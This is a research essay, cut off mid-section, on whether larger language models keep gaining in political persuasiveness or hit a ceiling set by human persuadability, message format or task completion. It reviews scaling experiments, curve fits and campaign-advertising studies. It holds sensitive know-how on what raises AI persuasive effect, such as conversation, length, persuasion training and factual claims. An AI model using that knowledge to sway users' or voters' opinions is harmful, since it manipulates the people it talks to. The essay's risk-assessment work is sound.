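# Whether limits on human persuadability cap gains from larger language models

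## What a ceiling on persuasion would mean and how to detect one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write political arguments that change people's opinions. In survey experiments since the early 2020s, the change has usually been several points on a 100-point scale. Over the same years, companies have built much larger models, which do better at mathematics, programming and most other tasks. Election officials and some people in the industry worried that each new generation of models would also persuade voters more than the last.

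Early evidence did not fit that picture. In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed Americans short political messages from 24 models (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 2025). Messages from Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models available, were not significantly more persuasive than messages from Qwen1.5-7B, a small, freely downloadable model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Claude 3 Opus's parameter count is not public. The researchers assumed at least 300 billion and cited unconfirmed reports of around 1.7 trillion for models of its class. On those figures, Claude 3 Opus was roughly 40 to 240 times the size of Qwen1.5-7B, with almost no gain in persuasiveness.

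A single flat curve of persuasion against model size is compatible with two explanations. People may move only so far on a political question, whoever is arguing. Or 200 words, read once, may be too little for a very capable model to use its abilities. These explanations lead to quite different forecasts about larger models.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The experiment begins with a policy statement, such as that the United States should abolish the electoral college. A computer randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which hears from a persuader, or a control group, which does not. The persuader, either a model or a human, delivers a single message, usually of about 200 words, or holds a conversation of several turns. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average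 ratings, in percentage points. If the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 52, the effect is 6 points.

Random assignment is the main way these experiments isolate the persuader's effect. Because chance alone decides who meets the persuader, the groups start out alike on average in their politics, mood and stubbornness, and the persuader is the only systematic difference between them. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker, since people's answers drift when researchers ask them the same question twice. In many experiments, researchers do ask for an opinion beforehand, but mainly to make the estimate more precise.

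The result depends partly on what the control group does. In the single-message experiment, the control group read nothing. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), most of the control group watched an unrelated video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that any effect of simply talking to a chatbot for several minutes would cancel out.

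The choice of measure matters even more. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale and then reduced each answer to support or no support. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the models they tested raised the share of supporters by about 20 percentage points on average. That figure is not comparable to the 6 points in the example above. A person who goes from mild indifference to mild support moves only a few points on a 0–100 scale but counts in full as a new supporter. To find out whether several persuaders all stop at the same level, researchers need to use the same measure for all of them.

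An average effect also doesn't show how far each person moved. An average of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. A limit on the average is therefore not necessarily a limit on each persuadee, the person whose opinion the persuader is trying to change.

Finally, detecting small effects requires large samples. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has 1,000 people, the margin of error on the effect is about ±2.6 points. Shrinking it to half a point would take roughly 28,000 people per group, though measuring participants' opinions beforehand reduces that number. This is why the main experiments in this field have tens of thousands of participants, and why even those leave some questions about the shape of a curve unsettled.

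### Size, compute and post-training

"Larger" has two meanings in this literature. Model size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Compute grows with size and with the amount of text, roughly as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

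where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments into which a model's text is split. The two measures can rank models differently. In the list of models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested, Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, for about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Qwen1.5-14B is nearly twice as large but saw only 4 trillion tokens, and took less than half the compute.

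Post-training, the training that follows pre-training, turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and answers in a certain manner. Developers can also use it to improve a particular skill, such as persuasion. It is a major confounder in comparisons by size, because a company's flagship is usually larger than its older models and also has newer post-training, so a difference in persuasive effect could come from either. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that two versions of one model, equal in scale and released seven months apart, differed in persuasive effect by more than AISI's statistical models would predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. To isolate the effect of size, researchers give identical post-training to models that have had only pre-training.

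### Three claims that sound alike

Persuasion shows diminishing returns to model size if each tenfold increase in size costs more than the last and adds no more effect. It has a ceiling if there is a level of effect that no increase in size would exceed. The limit is on the human side if the audience's prior opinions or attention set that ceiling, whatever the persuader's ability. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim is not by itself evidence for a stronger one.

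An invented example makes the gap between diminishing returns and a ceiling concrete. Let $N$ be model size in billions of parameters, and suppose that the persuasive effect follows one of two curves:

$$E_{\text{log}} = 5 + 1.5\,\log_{10} N \qquad\qquad E_{\text{sat}} = 9 - 4 \times 2^{-\log_{10} N}$$

Each tenfold increase adds 1.5 points on the logarithmic curve, but closes half of the remaining distance to 9 on the saturating curve.

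| Parameters (billions) | Logarithmic curve (points) | Saturating curve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 8.8 |

Both curves have diminishing returns. On the logarithmic curve, the first 1.5-point gain takes 9 billion extra parameters and the next takes 90 billion. But that curve rises without limit, whereas the saturating curve never reaches 9 points. Between 1 and 100 billion parameters, the two are never more than about half a point apart, which is less than most experiments can detect. They separate only for models larger than any in the imagined test, and those are the models a forecaster needs to make predictions about.

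The measuring scale eventually caps the logarithmic curve, since nobody can agree more than 100. If the average participant starts at 50, their agreement can rise by at most 50 points, and the curve above would reach that limit at $10^{30}$ billion parameters. The cap is therefore irrelevant for the average person, but it matters for people who already agree strongly beforehand.

Published accounts have conflated these claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) described both a logarithmic law and an "imminent ceiling" in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, the preprint of the single-message study. A logarithmic law has no ceiling, but they had a separate reason to expect one, since the leading models already wrote coherent, on-topic messages every time and so could not improve in that respect. The published version more carefully says "effective ceiling", meaning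 that further gains may be too small to matter. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, later left out this qualification in its public summary of the study, which said, "If we know the ceiling, we can prepare."

Even if a curve of persuasive effect against model size shows a ceiling, it cannot show that the ceiling is due to limits in people. Hackenburg and colleagues were more careful about this in their work on conversation, where they listed "hard psychological limits to human persuadability", which some theories of communication posit, as something that *might* restrain future models.

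### What would separate the explanations

If the limit lies in people, then once they have moved as far as they will go, no change to the persuader will move them further. Larger models, post-training for persuasion and better prompts (the written instructions a model receives) would all stop helping, and so would replacing the model with a gifted human. Weak persuaders could still fall short of the limit, but all strong ones should have the same effect.

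Some evidence appeared to support a shared limit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and reported insufficient evidence of an overall difference between models and humans. But failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, and even equal averages would be weak evidence of a shared limit, because both groups could be below it. The comparison becomes informative when the persuaders differ greatly in skill. A single persuader who exceeds a supposed limit refutes it at that level, but however many fall short, a better one might still exceed it. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points and championship debaters, after coaching, by 9.7. This shows that 9.7 points was not the limit for those audiences, but not whether 14 is.

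Results from prompts that fail to increase persuasion need similar caution. Chen and colleagues found that instructing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to argue with information lowered its effect on their measure of the share of supporters from about 17 percentage points to 13. The same instruction slightly increased the effect of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If they had tested only GPT-4.1, readers might have attributed the drop to an audience that had become less responsive to facts.

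If the format sets the limit, the effect should change when the format changes and the model stays the same. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post, compares this kind of limit to a chess game in which a far superhuman program loses to a mediocre player because it may use only half its pieces, and suggests that an AI allowed only 500 words might be in a similar position. The 2026 experiments include a clean test in which the researchers tightened the format. They held AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, about 50 words every minute and a half, when it would otherwise send nearly 300 words at once. Its effect fell by 4.2 points. The people it tried to persuade came from the same pool, so a change in human persuadability cannot account for the drop.

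When all persuaders use the same format, a limit set by the format looks the same as a limit on human persuadability, because in both cases better prompts stop helping and strong persuaders get similar results. Researchers can distinguish the two only by changing the format.

The remaining possibility is that increasing model size is an inefficient way to increase persuasiveness. Extra parameters might add knowledge and reasoning that a political argument hardly needs. Persuasiveness would then level off as models grow, but other improvements would still raise it, and people would be well short of any limit on how far they can be persuaded. In this case, we would expect results like AISI's, where a small open model trained for persuasion matched or exceeded much larger models.

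| If the curve flattens because of | Better training or prompts, same size and format | Richer format, same model | Strong persuaders in one format |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No gain | No gain | Same effect |
| The format | Little or no gain | Larger effect | Same effect |
| Size alone | Gain | Possible gain | Different effects |

More than one of these limits can exist at once. A format might cap the effect at 8 points when the audience's limit is 20. Researchers who removed the format's limit would still know little about how much higher the audience's limit is.

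### Why the slopes matter

To find out whether short messages hide a large model's advantage, an experimenter has to vary both model size and format, then compare the slopes, meaning how much effect each tenfold increase in size adds in each format. Testing one model in both formats is not enough, because even if a large model persuades people more in conversation than in a single message, conversation may help a small model just as much. In that case, the short message was not hiding the large model's advantage.

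In a hypothetical experiment, one model is a hundred times larger than the other. With single messages, the smaller model has an effect of 6 points and the larger one has an effect of 7. The experimenter then tests both models in conversations.

| Setting | Small model | Large model | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 6 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Conversation, if people stop at about 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
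| Conversation, if the short format hid the large model's ability | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Conversation, if size itself adds little | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, conversation beats the single message for both models. The slopes of the two rows differ by a factor of four, but it would be hard to tell the rows apart in an experiment with only one of the models.

Comparing how persuasion grows with model size in single messages and in conversations requires the same post-training at every size and in both settings. Conversations also differ from messages in length as well as in the chance to reply. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words, three times the length of a standard message, so a steeper slope for conversations might owe as much to length as to dialogue. The result can also depend on whether slopes are compared in points or in proportion.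 If a larger model raises the effect of a message from 6 points to 7 and that of a conversation from 9 to 10.5, the conversation gains more points, but both effects grow by one sixth. Hackenburg and colleagues met this problem when comparing political issues in their 2024 preprint, and left it open. For an election, points matter. The choice is less obvious when working out what causes the flattening, and researchers would do well to make it before they see the data.

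Some studies have used language models in place of people and varied both the persuader and the listener. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), five models argued with simulated clients over six turns while another model scored the dialogue after each turn. The stronger persuaders kept gaining as the conversation went on and the weaker ones levelled off sooner, as expected if short exchanges conceal ability. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) comes closer to testing for an audience-side limit because it varied the size of both the persuader and the listener, from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. The listener's size mattered far more. Against the smallest listener, the largest persuader did marginally worse than the smallest persuader. How easily a simulated listener is persuaded depends on its training, so neither result measures human persuadability. An equivalent study with people would keep the persuader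 fixed and compare audiences who differ in their prior beliefs, their knowledge and how long they are willing to listen.

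## How the effect of a single message levels off with model size

The idea that larger models soon stop becoming more persuasive comes mainly from a single-message experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in April and May 2024 and published in March 2025. Chen and colleagues, who later tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in conversation, point out that the most advanced models in that experiment date from 2024. The experiment is still valuable for its range of model sizes. It tested models from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, all with identical post-training, and two commercial models that were probably several times larger.

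### The experiment

The researchers took 22 models that anyone can download, from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families. Models within a family differ in size but mostly share their architecture and training text, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. The researchers briefly post-trained all 22 on the same 10,000 general instructions paired with good answers, and did not try to teach them persuasion. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had their developers' own post-training.

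Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, for a total of 30 messages per model and 720 in all. The positions included abolishing the electoral college and requiring Medicaid recipients to work. Earlier research had shown that short messages could shift opinion on all ten, and that neither Democrats nor Republicans were already close to either end of the scale. A lack of room for opinions to move is therefore unlikely to explain why the effect levels off with model size.

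About three quarters of the 25,982 American adults who took part read one message from a model, 5% read one by a human, and the rest formed the control group. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

The researchers sorted the models into four size groups and sent each group an equal share of readers. Because the groups contained very different numbers of models, some models had far more readers than others:

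| Size group | Models | Readers per model (approx.) | Readers per message (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07–7 billion parameters | 14 | 350 | 12 |
| 9–40 billion | 6 | 810 | 27 |
| 69–72 billion | 2 | 2,400 | 81 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 2,400 | 81 |

The published fit statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points. On that basis, the margin of error for a model's effect is roughly ±1.4 points for a commercial model and ±3.3 points for any one small model. The experiment measured individual small models poorly, though it measured them well as a group.

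### What the slope amounts to

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). For each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, the effect rose by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87). One unit of the natural logarithm means multiplying the size by about 2.72, which is an awkward step to think in. For a tenfold increase,

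$$1.26 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.26 \times 2.303 \approx 2.9 \text{ points},$$

with a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.3. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points.

This slope is substantial. A gain of 2.9 points is half the effect of an average model, and if the line continued, a model a hundred times the size of the largest ones tested would gain 5.8 points. The slope shows diminishing returns, but it isn't enough to support the claim by Hackenburg and colleagues that the leading models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. They supported that claim with direct comparisons between particular models and with curves that flatten faster than a logarithm.

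The direct comparisons are weaker than they look. Llama-2-13B, like Qwen1.5-7B, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. At the assumed size of 300 billion parameters for Claude 3 Opus, the fitted line predicts a gap of

$$1.26 \times \ln(300/7) \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

between it and a 7-billion-parameter model. But only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, so the margin of error on the difference is around ±3.4 points, and a real gap of two or three points could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also singled out these two models because they did well for their size. When fourteen small models have error margins this wide, luck alone will bring one or two of them close to the leaders.

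The slope held up better. It persisted when the researchers allowed for differences between model families, when they assumed that the two commercial models had at least a trillion parameters, and when they dropped Pythia-70M, the smallest model, whose messages readers often recognised as machine-written. Adding squared and cubed terms, which would let the line bend, did not significantly improve the predictions. The amount of training text predicted persuasiveness much less well than the number of parameters did. The slope varied between political issues.

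It is unclear which model size the 5.77-point effect corresponds to. Hackenburg and colleagues assign it to a model of 37.9 billion parameters, which they call the average size in their sample. But their method centres the logarithm of size, and the average of the logarithms corresponds to a much smaller model, of at most about 18 billion parameters, because 14 of the 24 models had 7 billion or fewer. The figure of 37.9 billion is probably the ordinary average, which the few largest models pull upwards. The predicted gain from one size to another is the same in both cases, but the predicted effect at a given size is different. For a 300-billion-parameter model, the line gives 8.4 points if 5.77 corresponds to 37.9 billion, and at least 9.3 points if it corresponds to the average of the logarithms.

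### Curves that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The logarithmic line was the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance. For the published article they also fitted four other curves, which they had not registered. The three most useful to compare have these standard forms, where $N$ is the number of parameters and the other letters are constants that the fit determines:

$$\text{logarithmic: } a + b\ln N \qquad \text{power law: } a N^{b} \qquad \text{log-logistic: } \frac{c}{1 + (N_0/N)^{b}}$$

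Of these three curves, only the log-logistic has a ceiling. It levels off at $c$ because $N_0/N$ shrinks towards zero as the model grows. The two curves outside this group, logistic and saturating growth, also have ceilings.

The researchers fitted all five to the individual answers of the people who had read messages from models, about 19,500 in number, and compared them in three ways. Two are standard scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

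$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $L$ measures how probable the observed answers are under the curve, $k$ is the number of constants in the fit, and $n$ is the number of people. Lower scores are better. Both formulas penalize each extra constant because a more flexible curve always follows the data more closely. For the third comparison, the researchers left out one language model, fitted the curve to the other 23, and predicted the average opinion among people who read the missing model's messages. They repeated this for every model.

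| Curve | Ceiling? | AIC above the best | BIC above the best | Error on left-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | No | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The saturating growth curve is clearly wrong, even though it has a ceiling. The other four curves fit similarly well. By common rules of thumb, a gap of 9.4 in AIC is substantial evidence for the log-logistic curve over the logarithmic one, but a gap of 1.5 in BIC is very weak evidence.

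AIC and BIC give different results because they penalise the log-logistic curve's extra constant differently. AIC adds 2 for it, and BIC adds $\ln 19{,}500 \approx 9.9$. The constant improved the underlying fit by 11.4, which leaves a net improvement of 9.4 on AIC but only about 1.5 on BIC. The logarithmic line also beats the logistic curve on BIC. Whether the data favour a ceiling therefore depends on how heavily one penalises a single extra constant.

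The AIC gap may also overstate the evidence. The fit treats every reader as a separate piece of information about model size, but there were only 24 models, and people who read the same message respond to the same strengths and faults. The third comparison is less affected by this problem because it leaves out whole models. In that comparison, the log-logistic curve's error is only about 5% lower than the logarithmic line's and 7% lower than the power law's. Even this comparison mostly tests predictions that fall between models of known performance. Forecasting the performance of a much larger model is harder, and none of the three comparisons tests it.

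The forecasts depend heavily on which curve is used. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The researchers wrote that the gain could have been as much as 5 points if a power law had described the data best. Extending the pre-registered logarithmic slope to the same sizes gives gains of 2.9 points at 3 trillion and 5.8 at 30 trillion.

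The logarithmic line gives a larger gain than the power law, which normally rises faster, but the two figures come from different methods. The researchers fitted the power law, among other curves, to individual answers. Half of those answers came from people who read messages from the four largest models, so the upper end of the size range had more influence on the result. The researchers obtained the logarithmic line's pre-registered slope from the estimated effect of each message.

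Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 1 point and 5 can matter a lot in an election, but their data can't show which to expect. They add that a log-logistic shape is consistent with recent theoretical work in other areas of machine learning, but this is weak evidence for a claim about voters.

### How much depends on two commercial models

The only models in the data above 72 billion parameters are GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for both instead of 300 billion, the two best-fitting curves beat the alternatives by a wider margin, with AIC gaps of 15 to 25, because moving the two points to the right without raising them makes the curve flatter at the top. The assumption of 300 billion was therefore cautious, but the strength of the case for a ceiling still depends on parameter counts that only the developers know.

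The two models also differ from the other 22 in their post-training. If that training made them less persuasive, the top of the curve would look flatter than size alone would make it. The researchers considered this unlikely. Persuasion is close to creative writing and argument, which developers want their models to do well, so training against it would risk damaging both. The researchers expected a cautious developer to make its models refuse political requests instead, and neither model refused.

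They also had some evidence that general post-training matters little for short messages. In a pilot study with 2,325 people, they compared three versions of Llama-2-7B that they had trained on different public datasets with one trained by Meta, its developer, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the four. But with at most about 580 people per version, the pilot could easily have missed a gap of three points. In the group's later conversation experiments, two versions of a single commercial model differed by 3.5 points. A gap like that at the top of the single-message curve would be more than enough to make a logarithmic trend look like a ceiling, or to hide a real one.

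### What larger models did better

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers measured several features of the messages. Only one, a basic measure they called task completion, predicted how persuasive a model was. Length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and the proportions of moral and emotional words did not. For task completion, each message earned one point if it was legible, one if it was on the assigned topic, and one if it argued for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, agreeing on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time and then scored the full set.

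Models that averaged 2 points or less had no persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models scored a perfect 3.

Four of the ten positions contained a negative, such as that the United States should *not* ban solitary confinement for juveniles. A weak model can easily get this backwards and write fluent, relevant text for the wrong side, which would fail the test with a score of 2 out of 3 and push readers in the wrong direction. GPT-4's scores were also least reliable on whether the text argued for the correct side, where they matched the human scores 91.5% of the time. Other research suggests that small models have trouble following instructions about persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at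 making its language more or less persuasive on request.

Task completion alone could produce a curve that levels off. Suppose, for example, that every message that passes all three checks moves opinion by 8 points and every other message has no effect.

| Parameters (billions) | Messages that pass | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 60% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 95% | 7.6 |
| 100 | 100% | 8.0 |
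| 1,000 | 100% | 8.0 |

The persuasive effect of a single message rises with model size and then levels off. The models in the table argue equally well, and the larger ones differ only in failing less often.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested for this by including both size and the task-completion score in their analysis. The coefficient on size then measures whether larger models are more persuasive than smaller ones that complete the task equally well. In the invented example, they are not. In the real data, the coefficient shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion remained a significant predictor. This suggests that larger models were more persuasive because they completed the task more reliably, which would leave the leading models little to gain.

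The researchers wrote that this conclusion "should be held lightly". They had not planned the analysis in advance. They could randomly assign messages to readers, but not task completion to models, so models that score well may be more persuasive because of some other strength that the researchers did not measure. Size and task completion also rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. Size could have a modest effect even if its coefficient is not significant. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues had made the stronger claim that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models. In the published article, they call it a potential mediator, meaning a possible step in the chain from size to persuasion.

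The list of features they ruled out is also less informative than it appears. They asked every model for about 200 words, so length could not vary enough to predict much. They did not count the number of factual claims, which strongly predicted persuasion in the group's later work on conversation. Their score also stopped at 3, so it could not distinguish an adequate argument from an excellent one.

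### Where this places the limit

According to the task-completion explanation, the effect levels off because good models had already mastered a simple task by 2024, which was to write a readable text on the right topic for the right side. This does not imply that readers had moved as far as they could. In the invented example, the curve stops at 8 points because the example assumes that a competent message moves readers by 8 points. A better message might move the same readers by 20.

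The explanation therefore accounts for the weakness of small models, whose messages often failed, but not for why competent messages from different models had similar effects. The readers or the 200-word format may have limited the effect. Models with general-purpose training may also produce much the same standard argument when asked simply for a persuasive message. The experiment varied neither the length of the messages nor the training of the models for persuasion, so it cannot separate these possibilities. Hackenburg and colleagues thought it plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text fails to bring out.

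### The 12-point ceiling

Both the preprint and the published article mention a ceiling of "approximately 12 percentage points", averaged across issues. Neither explains in its main text how the researchers arrived at the number. It appeared in the preprint, before they had compared any curves with ceilings, so it doesn't seem to have originally been the $c$ of the log-logistic fit. The logarithmic line reaches 12 points at about 5 trillion parameters, assuming the stated average size of 37.9 billion, or at a smaller size if the true centre is lower, and then keeps rising.

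The researchers had not trained any of the models to be persuasive. They wrote that such training might raise the ceiling, so their findings may be a lower bound on what a single message can achieve. They expected their results to hold for one-off messages from models that have no persuasion training and know nothing about the reader. They also noted that their participants were disproportionately liberal, Democratic and female. If those groups are easier to persuade, the measured effects are all somewhat too large, though the shape of the curve need not change.

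Single messages tested later have had effects well below 12 points. In their experiments on conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues also showed some British participants a 200-word message. They report an effect of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, which probably used about five times as much training compute. The difference is not good evidence of a gain from scale, because the two figures come from separate studies with different sets of issues, and the percentages printed beside the GPT-4o figure imply an effect nearer 7.2 points than 6.1. The British figures also can't be compared directly with the American curve, because the audiences and issues differ.

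The best evidence that the average effect was not the limit of readers' persuadability is how much the effects of individual messages varied in the American experiment. The researchers estimated that these effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after accounting for model, size, issue and chance variation among readers. The comparable figure for differences between models of the same size was about 1 point, so which message someone read mattered more than which model wrote it. If the messages' effects follow a bell curve around 5.8 points, about one in twenty messages from an average-sized model had an effect of more than 11 points. These messages were no longer than the others, and readers were assigned to them at random.

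This calculation assumes a bell curve, and failed messages from weak models probably account for part of the spread, which would make the upper tail thinner than the calculation suggests. The experiment also had only a dozen readers for each message from a small model, too few to identify the best messages reliably. Still, the estimate suggests that some 200-word texts persuaded people considerably more than the average text did, and that a model that always wrote such texts would have scored well above the others.

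## The case for a human limit from research on political persuasion

Political scientists have spent decades measuring how far campaigns can move voters. In the largest collections of experiments, campaigns usually move them by a point or two, and sometimes not at all. Professionals wrote most of the messages, for campaigns that badly wanted to win. If they could barely shift opinion, and their best work did little better than their average work, a more capable writer may have little left to gain. On this argument, persuasion levels off with model size because people change their views only slightly, no matter who writes the message.

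### Campaign contact shortly before an election

The most pessimistic evidence comes from Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They pooled 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted voters by mail, phone, doorstep visit or advertisement, and ran nine more studies themselves. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about 1 voter in 800 (0.13 percentage points). The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was 1 in 175 (0.57 percentage points).

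For the new studies, they worked with an organisation that sends canvassers to voters' doors. The organisation first recruited voters by mail for an online survey. The survey covered dozens of political, social and cultural questions, so that people would be less likely to connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then gave a persuasive talk at randomly chosen households and a placebo talk at the others. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door, so that voters who were out could not dilute the effect. Canvassers tailored the persuasive talk by asking each voter which issue mattered most to them and then describing the candidates' records on it.

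In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction from the one intended, with a margin of error of about ±2 points. Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain this, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. That was nearly three times the average effect in earlier experiments on primaries.

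Kalla and Broockman think the difference lies in what voters already have to go on. In a general election, the party label tells most people how to vote, and by the last weeks they have heard all the arguments they care to remember. In a primary, every candidate has the same label. The researchers expected contact to work in a general election too if it came early enough, but not to last. Four studies let them check (effects in percentage points):

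| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislative special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

The later measurements have margins of error between about ±3 and ±7 points, so the evidence that an effect vanished comes from the repeated pattern across them rather than from any single measurement.

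In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then offered them leaflets on two other contests. The conversations had no detectable effect on either race. The leaflet on a nonpartisan state supreme court election raised support for the endorsed candidate by roughly 9 points. The margin of error was about ±8 points, and some people may have had the leaflet in view when they answered the survey. Even so, a general limit on how persuadable these voters were would not explain why a leaflet did better than a conversation during the same visit. Voters had a party label and months of news to guide them on the presidency, but probably very little on the judge.

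The near-zero effect therefore reflects a limit in the audience, but that limit applies to choices between candidates. Most experiments with language models measure opinions about policies instead, which even a single short message can move by several points.

### How much advertisements differ

Skill could still matter even if the average effect is low, because the average could include a few excellent messages and many poor ones. To find out, researchers need to test many messages in the same way.

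Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The average campaign advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

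Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and candidates' advertisements about as well as those from outside groups. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.07 on the five-point scale for ratings and 2 points for voting intentions. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the small average did not mask large effects on some occasions.

These differences are small in absolute terms, but they are larger than the average effect. One published figure also overstated the evidence for uniformity. The researchers tested whether effects on voting intentions differed between groups of voters and reported a P value of 0.96. A P value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large by chance if the true effects were all equal, so 0.96 would mean the data showed no sign of a difference. The paper's *Errata* corrects the value to 0.096, which is close to the usual threshold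 for statistical significance. The same test on candidate ratings gave 0.0002, which is strong evidence that effects did differ. None of the corrections changes the paper's conclusions, and Coppock and colleagues had not claimed that the effects were identical.

A much larger collection gives a better estimate of the spread. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues obtained every relevant experiment that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had run on Swayable, a commercial testing platform, in the 2018 and 2020 election cycles. The archive covers 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. Because the campaigns could not choose which results to release, it avoids the bias that arises when only striking findings are published. Respondents watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement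 on a subject such as smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

They used a method that separates true differences between advertisements from the chance variation between samples of viewers. With its results, one can estimate how much a campaign would gain by always picking its best advertisement. If the true effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the best of $n$ advertisements has an expected effect of

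$$E_{\text{best}} = \mu + \tau z_n,$$

where $z_n$ is about 1.54 for 10 advertisements and 2.51 for 100.

| Elections | Average effect ($\mu$) | Standard deviation ($\tau$) | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are illustrative because they assume that the campaign can tell which advertisement is best, and because the 2018 spread partly reflects differences between races. In the presidential race, even the best of a hundred advertisements would gain less than a point over the average one. This small difference is the strongest support in the older research for the idea that better writing yields little.

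The gain is large in proportion, though, since the best of a hundred advertisements is at least twice as effective as the average. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign with $5 million to spend on advertising. At $200 a vote, an estimate from earlier research, untested advertisements would win 25,000 votes. Spending part of the money on finding the best advertisements would win about 15,000 more. The simulation assumes that differences between advertisements shrink by the same proportion as their average effect when the advertisements move from a survey to real life, which nobody had tested.

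### Theories of resistance

The small effects fit several theories of how people handle political messages. The theories differ on where in this process persuasion fails, and only some of them imply that a more skilled persuader would have no greater effect.

William McGuire, a social psychologist, described persuasion as a series of steps. A person must pay attention to a message, understand it, yield to it, remember it and finally act on it. Failure at any step is enough to stop the process. Suppose, for simplicity, that people pass each of the five steps with a probability of 60%. Then the message succeeds with

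$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%$$

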